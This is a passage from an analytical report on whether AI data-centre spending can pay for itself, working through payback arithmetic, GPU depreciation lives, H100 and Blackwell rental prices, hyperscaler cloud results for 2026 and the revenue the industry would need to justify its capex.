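The Bank of England warned in November that the growth of AI financing was making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. It also found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that Britain's financial system had been resilient. The sell-off involved falling prices but no large default, so it did not show how much the banks, insurers and guarantors in the chain would have to pay at the same time if one occurred.

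### Epoch AI's conclusion after the autumn

In August, Epoch AI concluded in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. That still looks right for hyperscalers and Anthropic. They raised very large sums during the worst weeks of the tightening, and the New Mexico dispute began with a shortage of power, not money.

The conclusion no longer holds for neoclouds that need to borrow on their own credit. Ad Valorem reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud capex for 2027 to 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the difference would pay for about 13 GW. The forecasters cited weak credit markets as well as delays in power, permits and bringing sites into service. Hyperscalers might build some of that 13 GW themselves.

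Projects that depend on guarantees fall in between, and TeraWulf's Kentucky site shows roughly how much a higher rate matters. The leases are worth about $19 billion over 20 years, or $950 million a year on average. At the 7.75 percent that TeraWulf pays at Lake Mariner, interest on $5.25 billion would be about $407 million a year. At Volta's 11 percent, it would be about $578 million. The rent would cover the interest in either case, so a higher rate alone need not stop construction. But the bonds run for only five years, and TeraWulf will have to refinance any remaining debt at the rates lenders want in 2031.

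## What a data centre must earn to repay its cost

A data centre can cover its interest for years and still be a bad investment, because it must also repay its original cost before its chips stop earning and give lenders and shareholders the return they require. A standard formula gives the yearly income needed for both.

### The payback formula

Money that arrives later is worth less, because an investor could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If the cost of capital is 8 percent, $100 today grows to $108 in a year, so $108 due in a year has a present value of $100. The present value of $100 due in five years is about $68. An investment repays its cost if the total present value of its future earnings, after running expenses, is at least its price.

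An asset that costs P and lasts n years, at a cost of capital r, must earn this much every year:

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For a $1,000 cost repaid over two years at 8 percent, the formula gives annual payments of $561. The first payment has a present value of $519 and the second $481, which add up to $1,000.

Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion, with $35 billion going on chips and the equipment around them and $15 billion on buildings, power and cooling. At Bernstein's prices, $50 billion would buy about 1.3 GW of capacity. Suppose also that the buildings last twenty years and that nothing has any resale value at the end of its life.

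| Cost of capital | Chip life | Chips, per year | Buildings, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5 years | $8.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 12% | 5 years | $9.7 billion | $2.0 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 8% | 3 years | $13.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $15.1 billion |

CoreWeave's debt cost it an average of 7.9 percent in the third quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Shareholders expect higher returns than lenders, so 12 percent is a more realistic cost of capital for a company that relies heavily on equity or has weak credit.

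How long the chips last matters more than the cost of capital because most of each payment for them repays the purchase price. In the first year, $6.0 billion of the $8.8 billion payment is repayment and $2.8 billion is a return to investors. Even if capital cost 16 percent, roughly the peak yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, the data centre would need to earn $13.2 billion a year. That is less than it would need at 8 percent if the chips lasted only three years. If the chips are paid off over five years, investors are still owed $15.6 billion for them after three years, which is more than the buildings cost.

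If the owner could sell the chips for half their original cost after five years, the total at 8 percent would fall from $10.3 billion to $7.3 billion a year.

### The price per chip-hour

The owner also has to pay for electricity, which Bernstein puts at $1.3 billion a year for 1 GW. That scales to $1.7 billion for 1.3 GW. Staff, repairs and insurance might add $0.3 billion, which is a rough assumption. With the $10.3 billion, the data centre must earn about $12.3 billion a year.

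At $7.5 million for a Rubin rack of 72 chips, $35 billion buys about 336,000 chips. Customers won't rent every chip for all 8,760 hours in a year. The share of hours they do rent is called utilisation, and an unsigned online guide, *gpu depreciation*, assumes it is 85 percent. That gives 2.5 billion chip-hours a year, so the owner must charge about $4.90 per chip-hour.

| Assumptions | Price needed per chip-hour |
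|---|---|
| 8%, five-year chip life, 85% utilisation | $4.90 |
| The same, at a 12% cost of capital | $5.50 |
| The same as the first row, with a three-year chip life | $6.80 |
| The same as the first row, with 60% utilisation | $7.00 |

An idle chip costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one. A take-or-pay contract moves the risk of idle hours to the customer, who pays whether or not they use the chip. Without such a contract, the owner can charge more per hour but has to keep finding customers. An owner who charges $4.50 an hour on demand but rents the chip out only 61 percent of the time earns about the same as one who is paid $2.74 for every hour.

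Both are real prices for the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Nebius has charged $4.50 on demand since 1 October 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at neoclouds stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Advertised prices can evidently be well above what most customers pay.

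Newer chips cost more to rent. The table adds September prices from the trading platform Ornn, reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and estimates from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to the next one, Blackwell.

| Chip | Ornn, early September | Nebius list price, October | Implied price, 28 November |
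|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $4.50 | |
| H200 | $4.56 | $5.40 | |
| B200 | $6.75 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | | $9.50 | $10.85 |

A Rubin chip does more work than a B300, so it should rent for at least as much. If the hypothetical data centre charged $9.50 for every chip, it would have nearly $22 billion a year left after running costs. It would repay its $50 billion cost, with an 8 percent return, in under three years.

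That result is better than a typical data centre would get, because short-term rents apply only to the small share of chips that are free at any moment. Most chips work under contracts signed earlier at lower prices. At $9.50, the data centre would take in about $18 billion a year per gigawatt. CoreWeave's annualised third-quarter revenue was only about $9 billion for each gigawatt it had running, partly because it has many older chips. The invented data centre needs about $9.5 billion a year per gigawatt, so at typical contract prices it might have little to spare.

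### How long the companies say chips last

Google and Microsoft have lengthened the period over which they depreciate servers from three years to six, and Meta from three to 5.5, according to the newsletter coai's *Burry was right about the chips*. Amazon, by contrast, took a $920 million charge in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, then cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development (Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*). It expected the shorter life to reduce its 2025 operating income by $700 million.

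Depreciating chips over too long a period makes profits look better until the chips stop earning. If an owner depreciates $35 billion of chips evenly over six years but they earn for only three, it then has to write off the remaining $17.5 billion at once.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach thinks Burry is right about the direction but is unsure of the amount. If chips last only three years, $176 billion now looks too low, because spending has grown so much since his estimate. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If 65 percent of that goes to servers and networking, as at Alphabet, depreciating the equipment over six years instead of three understates the expense on 2026 purchases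 alone by about $80 billion a year.

A three-year life would also wipe out thin margins across the industry. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. Halving the assumed life would roughly double that depreciation. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a warning in the Economist that server lives of one to two years could take $2–4 trillion off the market value of large technology companies.

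### Why a working chip can stop paying

Critics argue that newer chips make old ones unprofitable, and rarely that the old ones break after three years. DSHR's Blog (2025), written by an early Nvidia employee, compares AI chips with the machines that mine bitcoin. Miners depreciated those machines over five years, but better ones arrived so quickly that one estimate put their economic life at 16 months. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year instead of every two years.

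The comparison with bitcoin is imperfect. The bitcoin network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins however many machines join, so each new machine reduces the income of the others. Total AI revenue isn't fixed in this way, and customers may buy more AI as it gets cheaper. Still, as *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains, a chip's value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output is worth, whatever the accounts assume.

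How soon that happens depends on how much better the new chips are. If Rubin chips become plentiful and rent for the break-even price of $4.90, customers would pay for a Blackwell chip only in proportion to the work it does. On the same assumptions, the electricity and staff for a Blackwell chip cost about 50 cents per rented hour, or about 90 cents with its share of the building included.

| Output of a Rubin chip compared with Blackwell | Most a Blackwell chip could charge | Result for the owner |
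|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | $1.40 | Covers running costs and the building, with 50 cents left |
| 5 times | $0.98 | Barely covers both |
| 10 times | $0.49 | Switches the chip off |

Bernstein's figures for calculations per second support the first row. The second row matches the fivefold gain that the newsletter coai gives for running AI models. It also gives a tenfold fall in the cost per unit of output, which would require at least a tenfold gain per chip, since a Rubin chip costs more than a Blackwell one. The largest gains probably apply only to certain models and uses, so the first two rows seem more likely for most work.

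So a chip could easily run for eight years and still not earn back its purchase price. The chip in the first row is worth keeping switched on, but it contributes only about $3,700 a year towards that price. Evidence that old chips are busy therefore does not settle the dispute, which also depends on how much they earn.

### What rental and resale prices show

H100 rents fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered. According to *gpu depreciation*, they ranged from $2.50 to $3.50 an hour in early 2025, and one-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 that October. By March 2026 they had risen to $2.35. On Ornn's index, the rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month before early September. These sources measure rents differently, but the fall and the recovery were both too large to be explained by differences in measurement.

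*gpu depreciation* calculates that an H100 costing $40,000 must earn about 90 cents an hour, before running costs, to pay for itself over six years. That excludes any return for investors. With an 8 percent cost of capital, the payback formula gives $1.16. If the chip lasted six years, the low-point rent of $1.70 left 54 cents an hour for electricity, staff and the building, so the owner probably made little or nothing. If it lasted only three, it had to earn $2.08 an hour before running costs, so a rent of $1.70 was a clear loss.

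Most owners did not have to accept those rents, because their chips were under contract. In November 2025, *Charts of the Week*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, noted that CoreWeave's H100 customers were renewing at only 5 percent below the original price. But customers who renewed then may have had more reason to stay than the typical customer, for example because their data and software were already set up at CoreWeave.

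Customers have made long-term commitments to older chips too. CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. A neocloud executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* said his company still had chips in its fleet that it had fully written off in its accounts. Both companies have an interest in chips lasting, but CoreWeave's signed contracts are better evidence than opinions about how long chips last.

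Used chips have also held their price. Blockworks reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80 percent of its original value, and that the A100 has kept most of its value too. These figures may overstate what a lender could recover, because they come from a market in which owners sell relatively few chips at a time. A bankrupt neocloud might have to sell 100,000 at once, probably when demand was weak.

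In November, CoreWeave gave the strongest evidence that chips have long lives. Its managers told analysts that its Ampere and Hopper chips (the A100 and H100 generations) had rented for 30 to 50 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. Global Data Center Hub points out that the figures came from comments on a call, not a published price index, and that CoreWeave did not disclose how much of its revenue came from short-term contracts at higher prices.

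On the same call, the managers said prices across all products had risen about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. Compounded, the two increases come to 37.5 percent, near the middle of the range for older chips. Since prices for older chips rose about as much as prices overall, their increase reflects the shortage of computing more than the chips' age.

Other evidence points to scarcity. CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out" in August (Gerut, 2026). 정 attributes the rise in H100 rents to companies that could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware cites limited power as another reason to keep old chips, since owners can't always get a grid connection for new ones. Durability doesn't explain the rise in rents, because an H100 was just as durable in October 2025, when it rented for about half as much.

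Still, the increase is evidence against the harshest critics. Nobody would have paid more for chips that were four to six years old unless they were still reliable and useful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was wrong when he said of the older generation that "You couldn't give Hoppers away" after Blackwell began shipping. A five-year life looks reasonable for chips bought in 2020 to 2022, but it is a less safe assumption for chips bought in 2026, because nobody knows whether computing will be scarce in 2030, and new generations now arrive more often.

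CoreWeave's expiring contracts will soon provide a better test of how long chips remain worth renting. More than 130,000 of its chips come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026). The company says customers are already competing for them. If Rubin chips are widely available by then and the old chips still rent for more than $2 an hour, the case for long useful lives will be much stronger.

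### What falling AI prices do to the owner

Dubach reports that the price of processing a million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, fell from about $20 with the models of 2020 to about 7 cents with models of similar ability by early 2026. A chip that produced the same number of tokens as before would have lost nearly all its revenue, but a chip's output grows as engineers improve the software and design models that need less computing.

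The owner's result depends on why the price fell. Suppose a chip produces 20 million tokens an hour and the price then falls by 90 percent:

| | Tokens per hour | Price per million | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 million | 25 cents | $5.00 |
| Better software makes every chip ten times as productive | 200 million | 2.5 cents | $5.00 |
| New chips are ten times as productive, but this one is unchanged | 20 million | 2.5 cents | $0.50 |

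Software improvements can therefore leave the owner no worse off, provided customers buy ten times as many tokens. Hardware improvements mostly help whoever buys the next generation of chips. In practice, software and hardware improve together. Meta, for example, expects to make its AI model Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Fitzgerald. Any gain from software will also make Meta's existing chips more productive.

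So far, customers have bought far more as prices have fallen. Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose* reports that AI usage is growing seven- to twentyfold a year and the revenue from it three- or fourfold, which implies that revenue per unit of use falls by 43 to 85 percent a year. The newsletter treats this gap as a warning, but a data centre owner has more reason to compare revenue with the supply of chips. If spending on AI triples in a year while the amount of computing doubles, each unit of computing can rent for more even though each answer costs less, and something like this probably happened in 2026.

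The same arithmetic would hurt owners if revenue slowed while data centres already under construction kept opening. In June 2026, Gradient Flow's *The Bear Case for AI Data Centers* described chip rental as a low-margin commodity business with falling prices. Its timing was poor, since rents then rose for several months. Its stronger argument is that when chips are plentiful, owners compete to rent them out, and any gain in productivity goes to the AI developers and their customers.

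Some investors expect chips to gain value with age. *GPU and Compute Economics*, a collection of notes, argues that this can happen because better models turn each hour of computing into more valuable work. An H100 that once ran a model writing advertising copy might now run one that finds errors in software. It also describes cloud companies starting to charge by the token instead of by the hour, which can bring in two to four times as much revenue per chip. Charging by the token gives the chip's owner a share of the productivity gains, but also exposes the owner directly to falling token prices.

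A cautious investor would assume that rents fall every year. If they fell by 20 percent a year, the invented data centre could still break even over five years, but its rent would have to start at about $7.10 an hour instead of $4.90, and would end at $2.90. If the rent really could start at $9.50, it could fall by 37 percent a year, to about $1.50 in the fifth year, and investors would still get their 8 percent. A company that opens a data centre during a shortage can therefore recover its money even if rents later fall steeply, but one that opens two years later, with the same construction cost and much lower rents, may never do so.

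### What moves the result most

The table ranks plausible setbacks by how much each would cost the $50 billion data centre. In the baseline, the data centre must earn $12.3 billion a year to repay its cost at 8 percent.

| Rank | Setback | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rents average 40% less than the break-even price | $4.9 billion |
| 2 | Chips earn for three years instead of five | $4.8 billion |
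| 3 | Utilisation is 60% instead of 85% | $3.6 billion |
| 4 | Chips sit idle for their first year, waiting for power | $2.8 billion |
| 5 | Chips cost 20% more | $1.8 billion |
| 6 | Electricity costs twice as much | $1.7 billion |
| 7 | The cost of capital is 12% instead of 8% | $1.4 billion |
| 8 | Buildings last ten years instead of twenty | $0.7 billion |

The order depends on how large a setback seems plausible in each case. A 40 percent fall in rents is about what H100 owners saw during 2025. If a neocloud had to pay 16 percent on all its capital, it would lose $2.9 billion a year, and the cost of capital would move up to fourth place.

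The first three setbacks are also likely to happen together, because a glut of computing would lower rents, leave chips idle and force the oldest out of use. A long take-or-pay contract protects the owner from all three for as long as the customer can pay, so it is worth far more than a slightly lower interest rate.

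## The returns shown so far

No hyperscaler publishes accounts for a single data centre, so outsiders cannot check whether a real one earns what the invented one needs. They have to judge from the results of whole divisions, which contain four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. **Backlog.** Customers have promised to pay, but the supplier may still have to build the capacity, and the customer may fail first.
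2. **Revenue.** Customers have bought the service, perhaps at a price below its cost.
3. **Operating profit after depreciation.** Sales cover the running costs and the equipment's depreciation.
4. **Cash returned on the capital invested.** The owner has recovered what it spent, plus a return. This takes years.

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet now have a good deal of the first three, and Meta has some of the second and third. None of them has shown the fourth for its AI spending.

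| July–September 2026 | Microsoft | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Azure | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Google Cloud | Advertising |
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | $46.0 billion | $30.7 billion | $63.1 billion |
| Growth in a year | 48% | 39% | 103% | 26% |
| Operating margin | 53% (wider segment) | 39% | 36% | 20% (whole company) |
| Margin a year earlier | No comparable figure | 35% | 24% | 40% |
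| Backlog | $677 billion | $578 billion | $568 billion | No comparable figure |

Figures for Azure's revenue come from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and those for the profit of the wider Microsoft segment come from 杨's *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026).

### What the backlog is worth

The three backlogs add up to about $1.8 trillion. Alphabet's has grown fastest. It was $155 billion a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Google Cloud would need 4.6 years to earn its current backlog, up from 2.6 years a year earlier. Microsoft's figure is the least informative about AI because it covers all the company's commercial contracts, including ordinary office software.

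Anthropic has committed at least $278 billion to the three companies, equal to 15 percent of their combined backlog. OpenAI alone made up about 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog in January. Another $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing, cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

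Backlog lowers the risk that new data centres open empty. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had booked its capacity for 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). But a company that sells capacity before building it risks rising building costs. Higher prices for memory and other components have added $20 billion to Amazon's 2026 capex, according to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Amazon bears that cost wherever it had already agreed a fixed price with the customer.

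### How much of the revenue is AI

Azure, AWS and Google Cloud took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 56 percent more than a year earlier. Growth has sped up even at AWS, the largest of the three, from 28 percent in the first quarter to 37 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. Amazon projects that AWS will grow by over 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

The companies disclose much less about how much of this revenue comes from AI. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year in early 2026, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's summary, *Alphabet Reports Record $100+ Billion Quarterly Revenue with 34% Cloud Growth*. If all of that falls within Microsoft Cloud, the group of products that includes Azure and online office software, AI supplied between 14 and 19 percent of the group's revenue at the time. Amazon gives growth rates without dollar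 amounts. Large American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as a year earlier.

AI also increases sales of ordinary cloud services. A company that builds an AI agent needs storage for its records and a database for the agent to search, and Jassy told analysts that spending on AI and these older services rises together. That is good for AWS, but it means nobody can cleanly separate AI revenue from the rest.

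Google Cloud's 103 percent growth needs a different adjustment, because part of it comes from selling complete TPU systems to customers for their own data centres. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). If Google sells a system for $10 million, it records that revenue once, whereas renting the same system out for $3 million a year would bring in less this year but continue next year. Kurian said growth without the system sales was also very strong, but gave no figure.

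### Profit after depreciation

The profits of AWS and Google Cloud are the best evidence so far that AI data centres can be profitable. AWS's operating income rose 55 percent, to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's tripled, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, in a year when Alphabet's quarterly depreciation rose by half, from about $5.6 billion to $8.4 billion. Both businesses' margins rose as AI became a larger part of their sales. The margins should have fallen if the companies were selling AI computing at a loss to win customers.

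However, much of the depreciation at both AWS and Alphabet is still to come. AWS now spends $51.1 billion a quarter. If it divides that spending between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, and depreciates servers over five years and buildings over 25, a year of purchases at that pace will add about $29 billion to its yearly expenses. That is 41 percent of its current operating profit, so AWS has to keep growing quickly to maintain that profit.

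Microsoft's 53 percent margin shows little about AI because it covers Agents and Infra, a segment created this year that combines Azure with office software and server licences that were very profitable long before the boom. The gross margin of Microsoft Cloud, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, is a better guide. It fell from 71 to 68 percent between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. The three-point drop cost Microsoft about $1.5 billion in the later quarter, a noticeable amount but small beside its operating income of $38 billion.

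### Why advertising gains are hard to credit to AI

Meta rents out little of its data centre capacity, so it has to recover the cost through advertising or new products. Its ad revenue grew 26 percent because it showed 10 percent more ads and charged 14 percent more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

Better AI could explain both increases. If Meta picks posts that people like more, they stay longer and see more ads, and if it shows each ad to people more likely to buy, advertisers will bid more. But Meta could also have shown more ads per screen, or gained from a stronger economy or new advertisers. It was also using machine learning to choose ads years before the present boom, so part of any gain from AI may require few of the new data centres. Meta could measure the effect of better AI by leaving a random group of users on an older system, but it would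 still have to compare the extra sales with the cost of the extra computers.

Even without such a test, we can work out how much ad growth AI would have to produce to cover Meta's spending. One percentage point of ad growth is worth about $2 billion a year to Meta. At Epoch AI's yearly cost rates for servers and buildings, the roughly $140 billion Meta is spending in 2026 will cost it about $28 billion a year, before electricity and staff. To cover that, AI would have to supply 14 of the 26 points of growth, and the added revenue would have to last. AI would then have to add a similar amount to cover the spending of 2027. This is possible, but Meta has published nothing that would establish it.

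Even without the legal settlement, Meta's costs would have grown by about 36 percent, faster than its sales, and its operating margin would have fallen from 40 to 35 percent. Muse adds to these costs, and Meta does not yet claim a return from it. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" and should become profitable after large efficiency gains, once its revenue is "at scale".

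Meta also faces different risks from a company that rents out capacity. An AI developer that fails to pay rent can't ruin Meta, but no customer has promised to pay for Meta's computers. If Muse disappoints, Meta will have to find another use for the computers. For now it seems to be short of computing capacity, since Amazon lists Meta among the companies that signed new agreements with AWS.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was helping searches grow at their fastest rate in five years, but growth in search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Paid clicks rose only 8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months. AI may answer some questions so well that people no longer click on an ad. But without AI, many of those people might have left Google for a chatbot. In that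 case, the spending has earned a return by preventing a loss, but that return won't appear in Alphabet's accounts.

### The return on added capital at AWS

A rough way to estimate the return on this spending is to divide the growth in a segment's yearly operating profit by the capital added a year or two earlier. AWS is the best segment to use because Alphabet's data centres serve Search and its own models as well as cloud customers, and Microsoft has just changed its segments.

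AWS earned $17.77 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $11.43 billion a year earlier, Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports. Fitzgerald put AWS's capex at $51.1 billion, up 102 percent, which implies about $25.3 billion a year earlier. With all the figures multiplied by four to give yearly rates:

($71.1 billion − $45.7 billion) / $101 billion = 25 percent

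AWS therefore earned about 25 cents a year in extra profit, after depreciation but before tax and interest, for each dollar it was investing a year earlier. A company that pays 8 to 12 percent for its capital should be delighted with that. The result is fragile, though:

| Change to the calculation | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| A third of the extra profit would have come without the new equipment | 17% |
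| The new servers last three years instead of five | 16% |
| Capex from the latest quarter, with no time lag | 12% |
| AWS's prices are 10 percent lower | 7% |

**The time lag** between spending and revenue is a guess. A rack can start earning revenue within months of delivery, while a new campus takes a year or two. Using capex from two years earlier would raise the return, because AWS was spending less then. The 12 percent figure is too low, since much of the equipment Amazon bought this summer is not running yet.

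Some of AWS's growth would have happened without the AI spending, because AWS also sells storage, databases and ordinary computing. AWS can also raise its profit by cutting staff or keeping old servers longer, and those gains are not a return on new chips.

**Assets not yet in use** make the return look too low, because they are part of the capital but have earned nothing so far.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. AWS's revenue is running at $184 billion a year, so a 10% price cut would cost it $18.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of the profit it added. AWS earned that profit during a shortage, when rents were rising even for six-year-old chips.

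AWS has returned no cash overall, since its operating profit in the quarter was about a third of what it spent on new assets. Adding back depreciation would narrow the gap, but Amazon as a whole still had negative free cash flow. Most of the cash is going into new data centres, so the shortfall does not show that the older ones failed, but nobody can yet show that they have paid back their owners.

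### How much revenue would justify the spending

Several analysts have approached the question from the other end, by starting with the spending and working out how much revenue it requires.

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the best-known estimate of the revenue that AI data centres need to generate. He started with Nvidia's revenue from data centre chips, which was expected to reach $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled it, because chips are about half the cost of owning and running a data centre, and doubled it again so that the companies using the computing could earn a 50 percent gross margin. The result, $600 billion, is the revenue that one year's chips must generate over their whole lives. People often quote it as a yearly target, but that is correct only if companies keep buying chips at the same rate until the first ones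 wear out.

In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. It assumed that meeting demand would take about $500 billion of investment a year, and that cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue. That November, JPMorgan analysts estimated that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10 percent return on the spending the analysts expected up to 2030.

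Bain's figure is three times JPMorgan's mostly because Bain uses a different standard. A company that invests 60 percent of its revenue for several years would fail Bain's test during that time, but it could still earn 10 percent on the money if the revenue continues after construction stops.

All three estimates are now old. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, well above Bain's yearly figure for the whole world. In the payback calculation, the invented data centre cost $50 billion and had to earn $12.3 billion a year. At the same ratio, the $730 billion has to earn about $180 billion a year from computing, if all of it is for AI. AI developers also have to cover staff and other costs. If computing takes 58 percent of their revenue, as it does at Anthropic, final customers have to pay about $310 billion a year for five years just to repay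 what the four companies spend in 2026.

Comparing this with actual sales requires counting each customer's dollar only once. If Pell AI's customers pay it $1.5 billion and Pell pays Corvid Cloud $1.1 billion for computing, the two companies together report $2.6 billion of AI revenue, although only $1.5 billion came from outside the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell to customers at the end of the chain, were together taking in about $131 billion a year by the autumn. Adding the $37 billion from Microsoft's AI business gives $168 billion, which still counts some dollars twice because Microsoft rents computing to OpenAI. Including the AI that Google and Amazon sell under their own names would raise the total, but they do not publish enough to say by how much.

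| Target | Revenue required per year | Multiple of $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by four companies in 2026 | $310 billion | 2.4 |
| JPMorgan, spending up to 2030 | $650 billion | 5.0 |
| Bain, in 2030 | $2 trillion | 15 |

Azure, AWS and Google Cloud together take in about $440 billion a year from all their services, AI or not, which is still less than JPMorgan's target.

Revenue is clearly too small to justify current spending, but most of the equipment bought in 2026 has barely started work, so revenue growth matters more than the current level. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined sales grew about fivefold, from $5.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Another year of growth at that rate would take them past JPMorgan's target, and they need to grow by only about 49 percent a year to reach it by the end of 2030. To reach Bain's target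 by then, they would have to almost double their sales every year. Bain's target also rises with investment, and would be $2.9 trillion if investment were $730 billion a year instead of $500 billion.

### Whether customers gain enough to keep paying

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. The best evidence of this in the companies' results is how existing customers' spending changes after they try it. Kurian said that companies already using Google's Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later. This is more convincing than growth in total spending, which includes new customers who may be experimenting. But it doesn't prove that AI is worth the cost, because a company can spend more for a year or two before it finds out whether the tool raises its profits.

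The heaviest use is also concentrated among a few customers. Over twelve months, more than 2,600 Google customers each used at least 100 billion tokens, and about 75 of those used at least 10 trillion. If each customer used only the minimum for its tier, those 75 would account for about three-quarters of the tokens used by the whole group. Whether Google's AI revenue lasts may depend on a few dozen companies, some of which resell AI in their own products.

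Economists have measured the benefits directly, though mostly with older models. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant let them resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that suit chatbots. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, with no measurable effect on their pay or hours.

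The two results differ partly because the support agents had a tool built for one repetitive task, while the Danish workers used general chatbots for whatever they liked. Today's models can do far more than those either group used, so both figures probably understate the gains available now. But better models will not automatically solve a problem the Danish study identifies. An employer gains from saving an employee twenty minutes only if the employee uses the time to produce more or the employer can manage with fewer people.

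An employer that spends $3,000 a year on AI for an employee who costs it $100,000 breaks even if the AI saves 3 percent of the employee's time and all of that time is put to use. Employers would have to spend that much on about 100 million such employees to supply the $310 billion. If AI instead raised each employee's output by 15 percent, the employer would gain $12,000 a year per employee after paying for the AI, and would probably pay more if it had to. The revenue targets are therefore plausible if companies get gains like those of the support agents across much of their office work, but they look very hard to reach if typical gains stay near 3 percent.

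### Two readings of the same results

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent in the hours after it announced these results. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes analysts who disagreed about whether the fall made sense. Luke Lango thought Alphabet had a problem paying for its data centres, but not finding customers for them. Dan Ives thought the cloud figures mattered more than slower growth in Search. On this reading, demand exceeds supply, margins are rising despite growing depreciation, and cash is short only because the companies are building for customers who have already signed contracts.

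David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors agreed that Google Cloud had done its job, but wrote that "The problem is everything else", chiefly the fear that AI is taking business from Search. A sceptic could add that the cloud profits come from unusually good conditions. Computing capacity is scarce, companies have yet to record most of the depreciation, and some of the largest customers pay partly with investors' money. All three conditions are likely to change within a few years.

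The profit earned on this year's much larger investment is a better test of who is right than another year of high revenue growth, which both sides expect. If AWS grows by 40 percent over the next year, as Amazon projects, and keeps its present margin, it will earn about $24.9 billion in the third quarter of 2027. That is $7.1 billion more than in the same quarter this year, on capex of $51.1 billion, so the return on added capital would fall from 25 to 14 percent. To keep the return at 25 percent, AWS would have to earn $30.6 billion. If it earned $21.9 billion, the return would be only 8 percent, about what the capital costs before any tax.

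Profits in 2027 could still be high simply because computing is still scarce. The two readings differ most clearly on what happens once customers can rent chips without waiting. If AWS and Google Cloud still have margins in the high thirties then, the optimists were right that customers value the computing at more than it costs to supply, but if chip rents and margins fall together, much of the profit reported in 2026 came from the shortage.

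## Spending that rests on belief

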